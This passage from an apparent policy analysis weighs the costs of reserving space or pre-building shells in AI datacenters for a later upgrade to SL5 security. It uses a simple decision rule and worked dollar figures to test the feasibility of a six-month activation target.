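Whether to prepare depends on four numbers. Let *c* be the cost of preparing now, *p* the chance that the company will need the upgrade, *R* the cost of upgrading later without preparation, and *A* the cost of upgrading later with it. An unprepared company expects to pay *pR*. A prepared company pays *c* for certain and expects to pay *pA* later. Preparation is cheaper if *c* + *pA* < *pR*, which gives the rule:

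pay *c* now if *c* < *p*(*R* − *A*)

In the example, *R* is $2.2 billion, the midpoint cost of a retrofit with idle chips. If preparation cuts the shutdown to two months and leaves $250 million of security work to do, *A* is $630 million and *R* − *A* is about $1.6 billion. Reservations costing $70 million, roughly 6 percent of the construction budget, then pay off if the chance of needing SL5 is above about 4.5 percent. If the company can wait and upgrade between two generations of chips, *R* falls to $914 million and *A* to $342 million, and the reservations pay off only if that chance is above about 12 percent.

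To apply the rule, the company should convert *R* and *A* to today's money, because they are future costs. At 6 percent a year, a dollar due in five years is worth 75 cents now, which raises the lower threshold from about 4.5 percent to 6 percent. The reservations may also turn out to be wrong, which is a serious possibility while the SL5 Standard is a first draft. If there is an even chance that the final standard requires something else, such as a separate building, both thresholds double.

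Nevo argues that creating the option of SL5 does not in itself slow AI progress. That is true of research into new tools, but it is true of a building only if the preparations do not delay the opening. One month's delay would add $46 million to *c* and raise the threshold from about 4.5 to 7 percent, or from 12 to 20 percent with a well-timed upgrade. The builder should therefore prefer reservations that change the drawings, such as a wider corridor, to those that add a construction stage.

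A 12 percent chance of needing SL5 seems low for a laboratory that expects its models to approach automated AI research within the building's life, but it may be too high for a cloud provider with ordinary customers. Since the company can concentrate its protected work in one part of each large campus, the sensible scope is one hall or building per campus, chosen for its distance from the road.

### Activation within six months

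The SL5 Task Force aims to activate SL5 within six months, which seems to conflict with the warning by Thiergart and colleagues that nobody can add buildings and hardware at short notice. If they are right, a laboratory can meet that aim only by having the buildings and hardware in place before the six months begin.

The built projects support the warning. Livermore's power and cooling upgrade took about 23 months to build after the design was ready. In Utah, finding and fixing electrical faults took more time than the Task Force allows for the whole activation. A company that starts from an ordinary hall would probably spend its six months waiting for equipment.

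Work on chips and staffing also has to start early. Thiergart and colleagues say that security features in AI chips take years to develop, and that a customer has to involve the chip makers during design because it can't influence their plans afterwards. A laboratory also needs enough vetted people to staff the hall on the day it closes the hall to everyone else.

Even a campus with reserved space might miss the target, because the crew would still have to order panels, doors and filters, install them around the racks, test the shield and fix the leaks. Six months is possible but leaves no margin. To be confident of meeting the target, the company would need to build the shell and install the filters and vestibules in advance, then run the room as an ordinary hall until activation. That would leave the last doors, the final tests, the change of staff and network, and the accreditation.

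If that raises the advance payment from $70 million to $200 million, but the later upgrade then needs only $50 million of works and one month's shutdown, *A* falls from $630 million to $240 million. The extra $130 million saves a further $390 million if the upgrade happens, so on cost alone it pays off only if the chance of an upgrade is above one in three. If the upgrade is timed between two generations of chips, the chance would have to be above one in two.

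The case for building the shell early therefore depends on speed. A laboratory would activate SL5 when its model had become an attractive target, so each month without protection would be much more dangerous than a month in an ordinary year. If the chance of a $5 billion theft were then 20 percent a year, getting protection six months sooner would be worth $500 million. Adding that to the $390 million lowers the threshold to about 15 percent. Both inputs are guesses, but a company that finds them reasonable should build the shell, and one that finds them far too high should only reserve the space.

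The Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029 leaves little time for construction. At the US median of 24 months, a campus approved in October 2026 would open around October 2028. The Utah center missed its opening date, and a center started now and built at the same pace would still not be open in mid-2029. A company that wants the option in time has to include the shell, or at least space for it, in the campuses it approves this year.
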